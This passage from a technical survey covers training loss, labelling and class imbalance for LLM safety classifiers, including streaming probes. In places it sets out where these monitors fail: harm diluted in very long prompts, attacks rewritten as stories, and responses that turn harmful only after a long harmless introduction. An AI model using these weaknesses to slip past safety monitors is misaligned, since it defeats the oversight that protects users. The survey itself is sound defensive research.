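|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2 | 46.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 6.5 | 50.0 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| BingoGuard | 19.3 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 |

The first two models caught slightly fewer of the most severe responses than of those one level below. Yin and colleagues also looked at the probability that the models gave to the word "unsafe" on harmful responses. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, this probability averaged above 0.9 at every severity level, so it was of little use for distinguishing mild harm from severe harm.

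The researchers call this overconfidence, but the loss also rewards it. If a mildly harmful response clearly counts as unsafe, its correct score is close to 1. The score doesn't measure severity, but the decision to flag depends on both, because the best threshold falls as misses become worse relative to false alarms. An item scored 0.02 should pass if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for an insult, but should be flagged if a miss is 1,000 times as bad, as it might be for a nerve agent. A single score for all kinds of harm can't support both decisions, which is a reason to train separate classifiers for the gravest harms or to predict severity as well.

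### Labels made under another policy

A company may change its policy after its data is labeled. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse to diagnose or prescribe. A guard trained to flag all critical medical questions would raise false alarms on wellness advice. Many of the old labels were correct when annotators wrote them but are wrong under the new policy.

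A single judge can reverse its verdict when the written definition changes. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade the same responses under several published sets of instructions. Responses that merely repeated the harmful prompt averaged 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5 under one set. Under another, which told the judge to treat non-specific responses as refusals, they averaged 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

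Developers bring such differences into their training data whenever they combine public datasets. If two datasets are equally large and label the same kind of text in opposite ways, the score that minimizes the loss for that text is 0.5, which is wrong under both policies. BingoGuard's developers found that adding level 1 responses to the training data as harmful improved results on their own test but worsened them on others, probably because other policies count such responses as safe. They left level 1 out of the binary training data.

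The alternative is to relabel everything. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merged parts of nine datasets into 15 categories and found that translating the old labels directly introduced errors. It had three language models relabel every conversation, accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed, and sent the disputed ones to human judges. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a corpus of 1.9 million raw samples, which one language model relabelled as safe, unsafe or borderline. Relabelling makes the policy consistent, but the labels then depend on the judgement of the models that wrote them.

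### Labels written by models

Language models now label most large safety datasets because people can't read hundreds of thousands of texts at reasonable cost. By the usual test, agreement with human labels, they do well. On the 1,050 pairs that two people checked for Mishra and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with one person on 95.4% and with the other on 92.6%. The two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. Agreement was lower in the multilingual dataset *BabelSafe* (2026). Ten people labelled each sampled item, and their individual answers matched the model's labels 81.6% of the time. The majority answer matched on only 82.7% of the sampled responses, counting ties as mismatches. If most mismatches had come from random slips by individual people, taking the majority of ten should have removed many more of them.

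An overall agreement rate can hide a consistent error. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o tended to rate empty promises as harmful, such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. Even under one set of instructions that explicitly said to count these as safe, it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. GPT-4o-mini mostly made the opposite error when Kumar and colleagues compared it with human labels on 200 responses. It matched 93% of the labels, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it labeled safe.

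Consistent labelling mistakes are worse than the same number of random ones in that a classifier can learn them. If a judge always marks responses that open with "Sure" as harmful, the classifier can lower its loss by relying on the opening word. Testing won't reveal the problem if the same judge labelled the test set. This happened with the 41,944 pairs, where only the 1,050 audited pairs allow a comparison with human opinion.

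Synthetic generation can label responses without a judge. Yin and colleagues selected between 273 and 502 example responses for each of the four harmful levels and fine-tuned separate models to write responses in the style of each level. They labelled each training response with the severity level of the model that wrote it. This label records the intended severity, which can differ from the actual severity because a model meant to write dangerous instructions sometimes writes harmless ones.

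To make the binary training data harder, the team replaced easy responses with generated ones that an early version of their classifier had not flagged as unsafe. Some of these were harmless, so the team kept a replacement only if WildGuard or Llama Guard 3 classified it as unsafe. This filter removes mislabelled examples, but it also removes any harmful response that all three classifiers miss. For a rare kind of harm, those may be the most useful examples for training a new classifier.

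### Recording disagreement with soft labels

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, usually the share of annotators who called a text harmful. If that share is *q*, the loss becomes

*L* = −[ *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

and its gradient with respect to the logit is *p* − *q*, so training pulls the score towards *q*. A text that two thirds of annotators call hateful no longer pushes the classifier towards certainty. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this is the natural target, because a classifier already outputs a probability and only the training data force disagreement into a single answer.

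In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a deployed family of Polish safety classifiers this way. More than 1,500 volunteers gave over 60,000 ratings of 6,885 texts, and each text's training label for each of five categories was the percentage of its raters who chose that category. The team found that binary cross-entropy worked better than squared error.

For testing, however, Wróbel and colleagues had to convert both the ratings and the classifier's scores to yes or no. They counted a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters had put it there, and counted the classifier as flagging it if the score was above 0.5. If 55% of raters put a text in a category and the classifier predicted exactly that share, the result would therefore count as a false positive. The mismatch is small, but it shows that training on soft labels only postpones the choice of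 a cutoff.

Soft labels can also shift errors from one kind of text to another. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, encoders trained on soft labels matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. The encoders also treated more comments as contested than the annotators did. This could be a bad tradeoff for a safety classifier if everyone agrees on the gravest harms, although we can't infer from this study how soft labels would affect errors on text about weapons or cyberattacks.

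### The case for yes-or-no labels

A binary label can come from a single rating, so the ratings that gave Bielik Guard soft labels for 6,885 texts could have given binary labels to almost nine times as many texts. When harmful examples are hard to find, a wider range of them may be more useful than a precise measure of opinion on a few.

Yes-or-no labels are also easier to audit. A reviewer can check each answer against one written rule, and every error is either a missed harm or a false alarm, which is how Kumar and colleagues could tell that their judge mostly missed harm. Asking a separate question for each policy also avoids the confusion annotators face when they choose from a long list of categories.

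A system that can only block or allow has to make a binary decision, and finer labels don't necessarily improve it. When Yin and colleagues removed severity grading from BingoGuard's training, its average F1 score on three public tests of responses went from 84.1 to 84.5, and its detection rate on their own test fell by only 0.3 points. Much of the detail in a finer scale may not affect the decision. Ferrao and colleagues found that their annotators usually differed by one step on the four-point scale, often without crossing the line between safe and harmful.

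Binary labels can provide much of what soft labels offer. Averaging the ordinary loss over every annotator's vote gives the soft-label formula above, so a developer who keeps each vote as a zero or one trains towards the same score. The information is lost only if the developer replaces the votes with their majority. Keeping the votes requires no extra annotation, and it lets a later team count them differently if the policy changes.

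## How can one label for a whole response train a classifier that must decide midway?

Chat systems usually show a response while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the end may let the user read harmful text. A streaming classifier scores the text as each token arrives and can stop the response partway. Its training data rarely fit this task, because most datasets give each response only one label. A response labelled harmful may contain thousands of harmless tokens and a few dangerous ones.

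A benign label causes little trouble, because if a whole exchange is harmless, so is every prefix of it (the text up to any point). A harmful label means only that the exchange contains harm somewhere. If developers copy it onto every token, the classifier learns to label the opening harmful too, even if the opening is a disclaimer or a restatement of the question.

Streaming also adds two kinds of error, which Lenin and colleagues describe. A classifier may stop a response that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the dangerous part.

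### Why a shared opening gets a score of 0.5

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) illustrates the problem with two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text. Exchange A then turns harmful and is labeled 1, while exchange B stays harmless and is labeled 0. At any token in the shared opening, the classifier has seen the same text in both cases, so it has to give both the same score. Training pushes that score toward 1 for A and toward 0 for B, so the score settles at 0.5.

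If half of the exchanges that start with this opening become harmful, 0.5 is a correct forecast. But the opening contains nothing harmful, and a classifier with a threshold below 0.5 would stop both exchanges before any harm appeared.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a classifier trained to forecast from each prefix how risky the rest of the response will be. Forecasting can give an earlier warning, but it also leads to stopping some responses that would have stayed harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead wanted a probe that could score the opening as harmless and raise its score once the harm began.

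### Giving most of the weight to the highest scores

Their method makes two changes to the training of a linear probe. The first is to average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's logit at token *t*. Smoothing removes isolated spikes and keeps sustained evidence. Suppose that one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 around it have logits of −2. That token alone would score above 0.999, but the window's average logit is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.2. A harmful passage with a logit of 2 at each of 16 tokens scores 0.88.

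The second change is to the loss. The probe still has a binary cross-entropy loss at each position, computed from the exchange's single label *y*, but the positions no longer count equally:

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE( *y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ) ),  where *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ)

The weights *w*ₜ are a softmax over all positions in the exchange, so they add up to 1 and a long exchange counts no more than a short one. Because a weight grows exponentially with the logit, positions that the probe scores as harmful get most of the weight. As the temperature τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the highest-scoring position, and as τ grows very large, the weights become equal. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

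To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose an exchange has 1,000 windows with a logit of −4 (a score of 0.02) and 20 windows with a logit of 3 (a score of 0.95). A developer would want these scores if the exchange is harmful and the 20 windows cover the harmful passage. If the exchange is harmless, the 20 high scores are a false alarm.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
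|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.94 | 0.22 |
| Harmless | 0.08 | 2.92 |

With equal weights, the loss is high for the good result and low for the bad one. In the harmful exchange, the opening makes up 98% of the positions, and each has a loss of 4.02 even though its score is right. The softmax reduces the opening's combined weight to about 4%. In the harmless exchange, the false alarm covers only 2% of the positions, but the softmax gives it 96% of the weight. Penalizing brief false alarms this heavily suits streaming, where one flag blocks everything that follows.

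The weights also resolve the conflict between the two labels on the shared opening. In exchange A, the harmful passage takes most of the weight, so training does little to raise the opening's score. Exchange B has no such passage, so its weight spreads across the whole text and training lowers the opening's score. The probe can bring the loss on both exchanges close to zero by scoring the opening very low and the harmful passage very high. With equal weights, the average loss on the opening cannot fall below 0.693.

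Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because a logit of −4 would count for more than a logit of 3. In the harmful exchange, the opening, confidently scored as harmless, would again get nearly all the weight.

The drawback is that a score no longer estimates how often exchanges with a given prefix turn out to be harmful. In the example, half of them do, but the score is close to zero. A developer therefore can't derive a threshold from how bad each of the two errors is, and has to choose one by measuring error rates instead. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs.

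### How much the weighting helps

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes by training probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with both, only one, or neither. They ran the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. Either change alone lowered the attack success rate compared with using neither, and both together lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. A window of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse.

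The team also tried replacing each score with the highest score so far. This matches a streaming system, which cannot take back a flag, but it did worse, even when they phased it in gradually. With this method, only the highest-scoring position receives a gradient, which can make training difficult.

These tests counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point before the end, so they do not show whether the weighting kept the probe from flagging harmless openings, as it was meant to. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

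For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a group at Ant Group built a benchmark to test the timing directly. Some responses in it start with background information or a disclaimer before turning harmful, and others continue a similar opening safely. The group marked the first unsafe sentence in each harmful response, then trained probes with different losses using the same data, architecture and underlying model.

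Averaged over three test sets, the AUROC for telling harmful from harmless tokens was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with a reproduction of Anthropic's loss. The gain was largest, from 0.918 to 0.953, on the 210 responses that people had checked by hand. The average F1 score for whole responses rose less, from 0.854 to 0.865. This is consistent with the weighting mainly helping a probe find where harm begins.

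The same group points out that the logits carry little information about harm at the start of training, so a token that scores high by chance gets a large weight and can amplify the noise. Their own loss keeps the weights nearly equal until the scores have spread out. It also reached 0.948, so the problem seems to have done little lasting damage to the ranking of tokens in this experiment. Their loss did raise the F1 score for whole responses to 0.873.

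### Short harmful passages in long texts

The way a classifier pools its tokens into one score matters most when the harmful part is short relative to the whole text. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each with a logit of 10, and all other tokens have a logit of −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4, and the classifier is almost certain of harm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.999, almost the same as it would be without the request.

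Kramár and colleagues compared pooling methods on such prompts. They placed requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between large blocks of code, and made benign prompts of similar length from ordinary coding questions. All but one of the probes in the table were trained only on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
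| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention-weighted average gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but ordinary tokens can still outweigh them in a very long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those tokens have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

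Taking a maximum avoids dilution because harmless text can't lower it. But each additional token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million has a misleadingly high score, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a prompt is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Probes that used a maximum didn't always raise so many false alarms. One flagged only 1.9% of the benign long prompts and missed 1.7% of the attacks.

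The moving-average design comes from Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study of representation re-use. They trained the probe on averages, but at test time they used the maximum of a moving average of the token scores. This clearly beat the plain average in their tests on bioweapons prompts. On the cyberattack data, the same design flagged 75% of the benign multi-turn conversations about security, so a method that works in one field may need retuning in another.

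In the last design in the table, a short passage can dominate its own ten-token window, but a single stray token is less likely to. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further experiments, although it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, compared with 23% for the same probe with single-token maxima. Training on long prompts also solved the dilution problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

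Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, but the same dilution can occur in the softmax weights in Anthropic's loss. In the invented example above, the harmless opening of 1,000 windows had 4% of the weight. An opening of 100,000 windows with the same logits would have 82%, and training on the harmful label would again raise the score of harmless text. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the 82% to 0.4%, but training would then depend on fewer positions.

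### Treating a response as a bag of tokens

Multiple-instance learning is machine learning for problems in which only a group has a label, but the cause of that label lies in a few members. The group is called a "bag" and its members "instances". *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) applies this to models that take both images and text, with the response as the bag and the model's activations at each token as the instances.

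Their classifier, OutGuard, computes a weight *a*ᵢ for each token from its activations *h*ᵢ and forms a weighted average:

*v* = *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ

The weights are learned and add up to 1. A linear layer turns *v* into one score, and binary cross-entropy compares that score with the response's label. Anthropic's loss applies the label at every position and then weights the losses, whereas OutGuard combines the tokens first and applies the label once. No token has to match the label on its own, so OutGuard's loss doesn't count harmless tokens in a harmful response as errors.

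The label still doesn't identify the harmful tokens, so Li and Zhan add two terms to the loss. One penalises weights spread evenly over the response. The other makes the activations of the highest-weighted tokens resemble each other and differ from those of the remaining tokens. When they removed either term, no layer's classifier met their standard for use. They counted this as total failure, so the ablation doesn't show how much worse the classifiers became.

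On responses from the model LLaVA 1.6, OutGuard missed 5.5% of harmful outputs and blocked 7.5% of safe ones. A competing classifier retrained on the same labels missed 9.5% and blocked 11.2%. On benign questions that only sound dangerous, OutGuard still blocked 58%, compared with 71% for the competitor. The loss also doesn't reward the classifier for reacting promptly when harm begins, because the formulation trains it to judge a set of tokens without regard to their order.

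### Labelling the point where harm begins

Developers can avoid the mismatch by labelling tokens instead of whole responses. Lenin and colleagues mark the onset, the first character of the passage that makes a response unsafe. Tokens before the onset are labelled 0 and later ones 1. Tokens within 16 positions of the onset count three to five times as much in the loss, because they determine when the classifier flags the response.

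Finding where harm begins in existing data takes a lot of work. The Qwen Team's streaming guard gets its labels by generating several continuations from each prefix and checking how many are unsafe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes attempts that take less work, such as asking GPT-4o-mini to make a response harmless by deleting words and labelling the deleted words harmful. The method that worked best in that paper labels the content words in a harmful sentence and skips words like "the" and "of". When the Ant Group team inspected the resulting dataset, they found many doubtful labels, partly because a word's harmfulness depends on the words around it.

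Exact token labels also don't help if few unsafe responses in the data open harmlessly. In the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so their token labels just repeated the response label. The guard learned to lower its loss by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. When tested on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

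They first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, which halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated 106,043 new responses in which every safe response had an unsafe counterpart, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. Fine-tuning on these and averaging the new weights with the old ones raised the mean F1 score on six public tests from 72.8 to 83.6.

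### How early the evidence appears

A classifier trained on whole responses may still work on unfinished ones. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on complete responses from their corpus of 41,944 pairs, then showed them only the first part of each test response. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%.

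Those four ranked the pairs fairly well from the prompt alone, reaching 55–72% of their full-response AUPRC, so only part of the result reflects what they read in the response. Llama Guard 3 is a clearer test because it ranked the pairs barely better than chance from the prompt alone. Its AUPRC was 0.78 after 30% of the response and 0.885 after the whole response.

The early signal probably comes largely from how models usually write. Whether a response refuses or complies tends to be clear from its first few words. If harmful responses in this corpus begin as abruptly as those in the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, the first third of a response will usually include some of the harm. Responses that turn harmful late would be a harder test, and an attacker could produce them by asking for a long harmless introduction.

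AUPRC also measures how well a classifier ranks responses, but a live system has to decide whether to stop each one. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stops responses, so they could not report how many safe responses it would interrupt or how much harmful text would be released before it stopped a harmful one. A live monitor also couldn't check at 30% of a response, because the final length is unknown while the model is still writing, so it would need to check at fixed token counts. Mishra and colleagues suggest holding back the first tokens until the first check, which delays the response slightly, and continuing to block prompts outright for the most severe kinds of harm.

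## What happens to training when harmful examples are scarce, and do the usual remedies work?

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier that ignores the text and scores every exchange 0.001 has an accuracy of 99.9% at any ordinary threshold. Its average loss is

−(0.001 ln 0.001 + 0.999 ln 0.999) = 0.008

and it catches no harm. An untrained classifier that scores everything 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so training could cut the loss by 99% and teach the classifier nothing except the prevalence.

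Harmful exchanges still have a substantial effect on binary cross-entropy training when they are rare. If the classifier scores every exchange at 0.001, the 100 harmful exchanges together push the logit up as hard as the 99,900 benign ones push it down. Suppose a phrase occurs in 50 harmful and 50 benign exchanges. Scoring those 100 exchanges at 0.5 instead would cut the total loss by about a third. At any prevalence, the score with the lowest expected loss is the true probability of harm.

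A hundred harmful examples are too few to learn from. A kind of request that makes up 2% of harmful traffic has a 13% chance of not appearing among them. With so few examples, a large network is also more likely to rely on their accidental details.

### Why the number of positives matters most

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) shows how much a rare class limits learning in logistic regression, the model behind a linear probe. As the dataset grows and positives become an ever smaller share of it, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*₁, where *n*₁ is the number of positives. This rate does not depend on the total number of examples.

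In Wang's simulation, the dataset grew from 1,000 items with about 20 positives to 1,000,000 items with about 160. The average squared error of the estimated slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold growth in positives and far from the thousandfold growth in data.

A simpler calculation gives the intuition. To learn whether a feature is higher in harmful texts than in benign ones, one can compare its average in the two groups. If the feature has variance σ² in each group, the difference between the averages has variance

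σ² (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)

where *n*₀ is the number of benign texts. With 100 harmful and 99,900 benign texts, the bracket is 0.01001. Discarding all but 1,000 benign texts raises it only to 0.011. Discarding all but 100 doubles it to 0.020, and finding another 100 harmful texts would halve it.

Wang proves the corresponding result for logistic regression. Dropping most negatives does not reduce accuracy in the limit, as long as those kept still far outnumber the positives. In a simulation with 100,000 items and about 400 positives, keeping a tenth of the negatives gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all of them. Keeping only about as many negatives as positives was clearly worse.

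Duplicating positives adds no information and can do harm. If each positive gets a random number of extra copies, λ on average, and the loss gives each copy proportionally less weight, the variance of the estimate grows by the factor

1 + λ / (1 + λ)²

This is 1.25 at λ = 1, so doubling the positives this way makes the estimate as uncertain as if a fifth of them were missing. The uncertainty increases because the number of copies is random. Copying every positive equally often, with weights to match, would leave the estimate unchanged. If the copies keep their full weight, the estimate can become even less accurate.

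*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the theory to nonlinear models, including neural networks. It assumes that the model can express the true probabilities and that a positive is improbable whatever the features are. The second assumption is reasonable for predicting crashes from phone use, because phoning while driving raises the risk but most calls still end without a crash. It fails for predicting COVID-19 infection from household contact, because living with an infected person makes infection likely. It also fails for many harmful texts, since an explicit request for a nerve-agent recipe, for example, is almost certainly harmful. The theory is therefore a better guide to ambiguous requests than to blatant ones.

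### Training at one prevalence and deploying at another

Dropping benign examples changes the prevalence in the training data, and with it the meaning of every score. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence, the odds that a text *x* is harmful are

π / (1 − π) × P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | benign)

The fraction on the right says how much more typical the text is of harmful texts than of benign ones, and it does not depend on prevalence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a change of prevalence from π to π′ shifts every logit by the same amount:

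*z*′ = *z* − ln(π / (1 − π)) + ln(π′ / (1 − π′))

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, the middle term is zero. A score of 0.99 is a logit of 4.60. If one text in 10,000 is harmful in use, the last term is −9.21, and the corrected logit of −4.61 gives a probability of about 1%. The probability is low because texts with this score are only 99 times as common among harmful texts as among benign ones, while there are 9,999 benign texts for every harmful one.

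The shift doesn't change how the texts are ranked, so a developer can adjust the threshold instead of correcting the scores. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is a true probability of about 0.1%, which corresponds to a score of 0.91 from the balanced classifier in this stream.

The correction magnifies small errors in scores near 1. A balanced score of 0.99 corresponds to a 1% chance of harm in the same stream, while 0.999 corresponds to 9%. A classifier that is slightly overconfident on its balanced training data can therefore overstate the risk in live traffic ninefold.

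A single constant also works only if the developer dropped benign examples at random. Wang, Zhang and Wang recommend keeping more of the negatives that a preliminary model scores highly, because these hard negatives are more informative. If a negative *x* has probability π(*x*) of staying in the sample, their method adds −ln π(*x*) to the logit during training and omits it when the classifier is used. The offset is 0.7 for a hard negative kept half the time and 4.6 for an easy one kept 1% of the time. On advertising data with more than 300 billion records, this method ranked clicks better than random sampling did. Results were best when easy negatives also had a reasonable chance of selection. A developer who adds hard negatives by hand without recording how often each kind would occur cannot calculate this offset.

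Near-balanced training sets are common among safety classifiers. *DT-Guard* aimed for a fixed mixture and ended with 811,897 samples, of which 55% were safe, 39% unsafe and 6% borderline. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier on a near-balanced set of about 11,000 benign and harmful instructions. Its system refuses a query outright if the harmful probability exceeds the benign one by a set margin. On ordinary traffic, a query that barely meets this condition would usually be harmless.

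Balancing makes sense when harmful and benign examples are equally hard to collect, but benign text is usually easier to collect, and the rare-events theory suggests keeping many benign examples per harmful one. The true prevalence of harmful examples may also be far below any rate developers call natural. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage with data that were 7.18% unsafe, a rate they took from an earlier study of conversations with AI. The public chat logs they drew on had 21,012 distinct prompts. Automatic filters picked out 930 of these, and annotators found 48 of them unsafe, or 0.2% of all the prompts. Most of the other unsafe examples came from a bulletin board or from a model that rewrote safe prompts into unsafe ones.

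### Class weights, resampling and focal loss

Developers have several ways to make rare positives count for more. A class weight *w* multiplies the loss on harmful examples:

*L* = −[ *w* *y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

If a share *q* of some indistinguishable texts is harmful, the best score is no longer *q* but

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

The weight multiplies the odds by *w*, exactly as a change in prevalence would. A common choice is the ratio of benign to harmful examples, which is 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. A text with a 2% chance of being harmful then gets a score of 0.95.

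Oversampling repeats harmful examples, and undersampling discards benign ones. Including each harmful example ten times multiplies the odds of harm by ten, as does keeping one benign example in ten. The text with a 2% chance of harm then scores 0.17. With the 100,000 exchanges above, oversampling gives 100,900 training examples and undersampling 10,090. Undersampling therefore takes far less compute, and by the variance formula it adds only about 1% to the uncertainty.

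Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the classifier already gets right. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) gives the formula as

FL = −α (1 − *p*ₜ)^γ ln *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label, α is an optional class weight, and γ sets how strongly the formula reduces the loss on easy examples. At γ = 2 and α = 1, the loss on a benign text scored 0.01 falls 10,000-fold, while the loss on a harmful text scored 0.01 falls by only 2%, so the easy benign majority contributes almost nothing to the total loss.

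The discount also changes which score minimises the expected loss. At γ = 2, that score is 0.19 for a text with a 2% chance of harm, 0.07 for one with a 0.1% chance, and 0.81 for one with a 98% chance. Focal loss therefore pulls both low and high scores towards the middle. The texts stay in the same order, but no single constant can convert the scores back to probabilities.

| Training method | Best score for a text with a 2% chance of harm | Correction to the logit |
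|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.02 | None |
| Class weight of 999 | 0.95 | Subtract 6.9 |
| Each harmful example ten times | 0.17 | Subtract 2.3 |
| One benign example in ten | 0.17 | Subtract 2.3 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.19 | A curve, not a constant |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all five methods would rank texts identically, and a developer could get the same decisions from any of them by moving the threshold. The remedies can therefore help only when real training falls short of these ideal conditions. For example, networks learn from small batches, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, 97% of batches of 32 examples contain no harmful example. Oversampling and undersampling put harmful examples into more batches, which a class weight cannot do.

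Developers tend to give practical reasons for using focal loss. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* adopted it because language models trained on imbalanced tables had high accuracy but a low AUROC, the same failure as a classifier that scores everything 0.001. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, used it because most of the public datasets its developers merged had labels only for hate, which left few positives for other categories of harm. The developers also added synthetic examples written in the style of the prompts they expected in use. Unlike reweighting or duplicating existing examples, this can introduce wording that the classifier has not seen.

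Chu and colleagues tested undersampling by comparing their main model, trained on 16,267 prompts, with one trained on a balanced set of 2,336. Based on the percentage of unsafe prompts in each set, both had about 1,168 unsafe examples, so the main difference was that the larger set had 13 times as many benign ones.

| Training data | Recall | False-positive rate | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.970 |
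| 50% unsafe | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 |

The test set had only 665 prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. The balanced model caught three more unsafe prompts and raised about four more false alarms, roughly what we would expect if its scores were simply higher. The small drop in AUPRC suggests that the discarded benign prompts had helped the ranking a little, as the theory predicts when the two classes become equal in size. With so few errors, though, the difference could be due to chance.

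### Why weights can stop working

Class weights can lose their effect when large networks are trained for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

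This is because a large network can fit its training data perfectly. Loss weights determine which errors a model makes when it can't avoid making some. If it classifies every training example correctly, there are no training errors for the weights to shift, and the model can keep lowering the loss by making all its logits larger in magnitude.

The arithmetic of the loss explains why the weights fade. Let *m* be an example's margin, meaning its logit counted as positive when the classification is right. For a large margin the loss is about e^(−*m*), and with a weight it is

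*w* e^(−*m*) = e^(−(*m* − ln *w*))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5, which is a lot when margins are around 5 but hardly matters if they have grown to 500. For linear models and data that a straight boundary can separate, theorists have proved that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever the weights. Oversampling by exact copies has the same weakness because it doesn't move that boundary either.

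Undersampling did change the final predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, because removing examples can change which of them lie nearest the decision boundary. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of class weights by keeping the logits from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore that effect.

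*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) attributes poor results on rare classes to noise. In their model, accidental features of the majority examples dominate the weights that should recognise the minority class.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem comes from the shape of the loss, not from large networks. The loss on a correctly classified example falls exponentially as its margin grows, so a weight only shifts the margin by a fixed amount. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin. With a weight *w*, the loss is *w*/*m* and the size of its slope is *w*/*m*², so an example with a weight of 256 has the same slope as an unweighted example when the weighted example's margin is 16 times as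 large. This ratio stays the same however large the margins become.

In the theoretical setting, a classifier trained with cross-entropy under severe imbalance has an error rate of at least one in eight on balanced test data, while the weighted slow-falling loss can bring the error close to zero. The best weight in this setting is roughly the cube of the class ratio. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. But stopping training early made weights useful with both losses, and ordinary cross-entropy with undersampling was highly competitive. A developer who adopts the new loss would need to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities.

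*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) reproduced the original finding. Vo again trained networks on images of cats and dogs, and the effect of the weights vanished after about 230 passes through the data. With one class up to 16 times as common as the other, weighting corrected the imbalance for simple models on artificial data but not for the image networks. L2 regularisation made no difference in the imbalanced case. The study used three runs per setting and did not test the slow-falling loss, so it does not settle what causes the problem.

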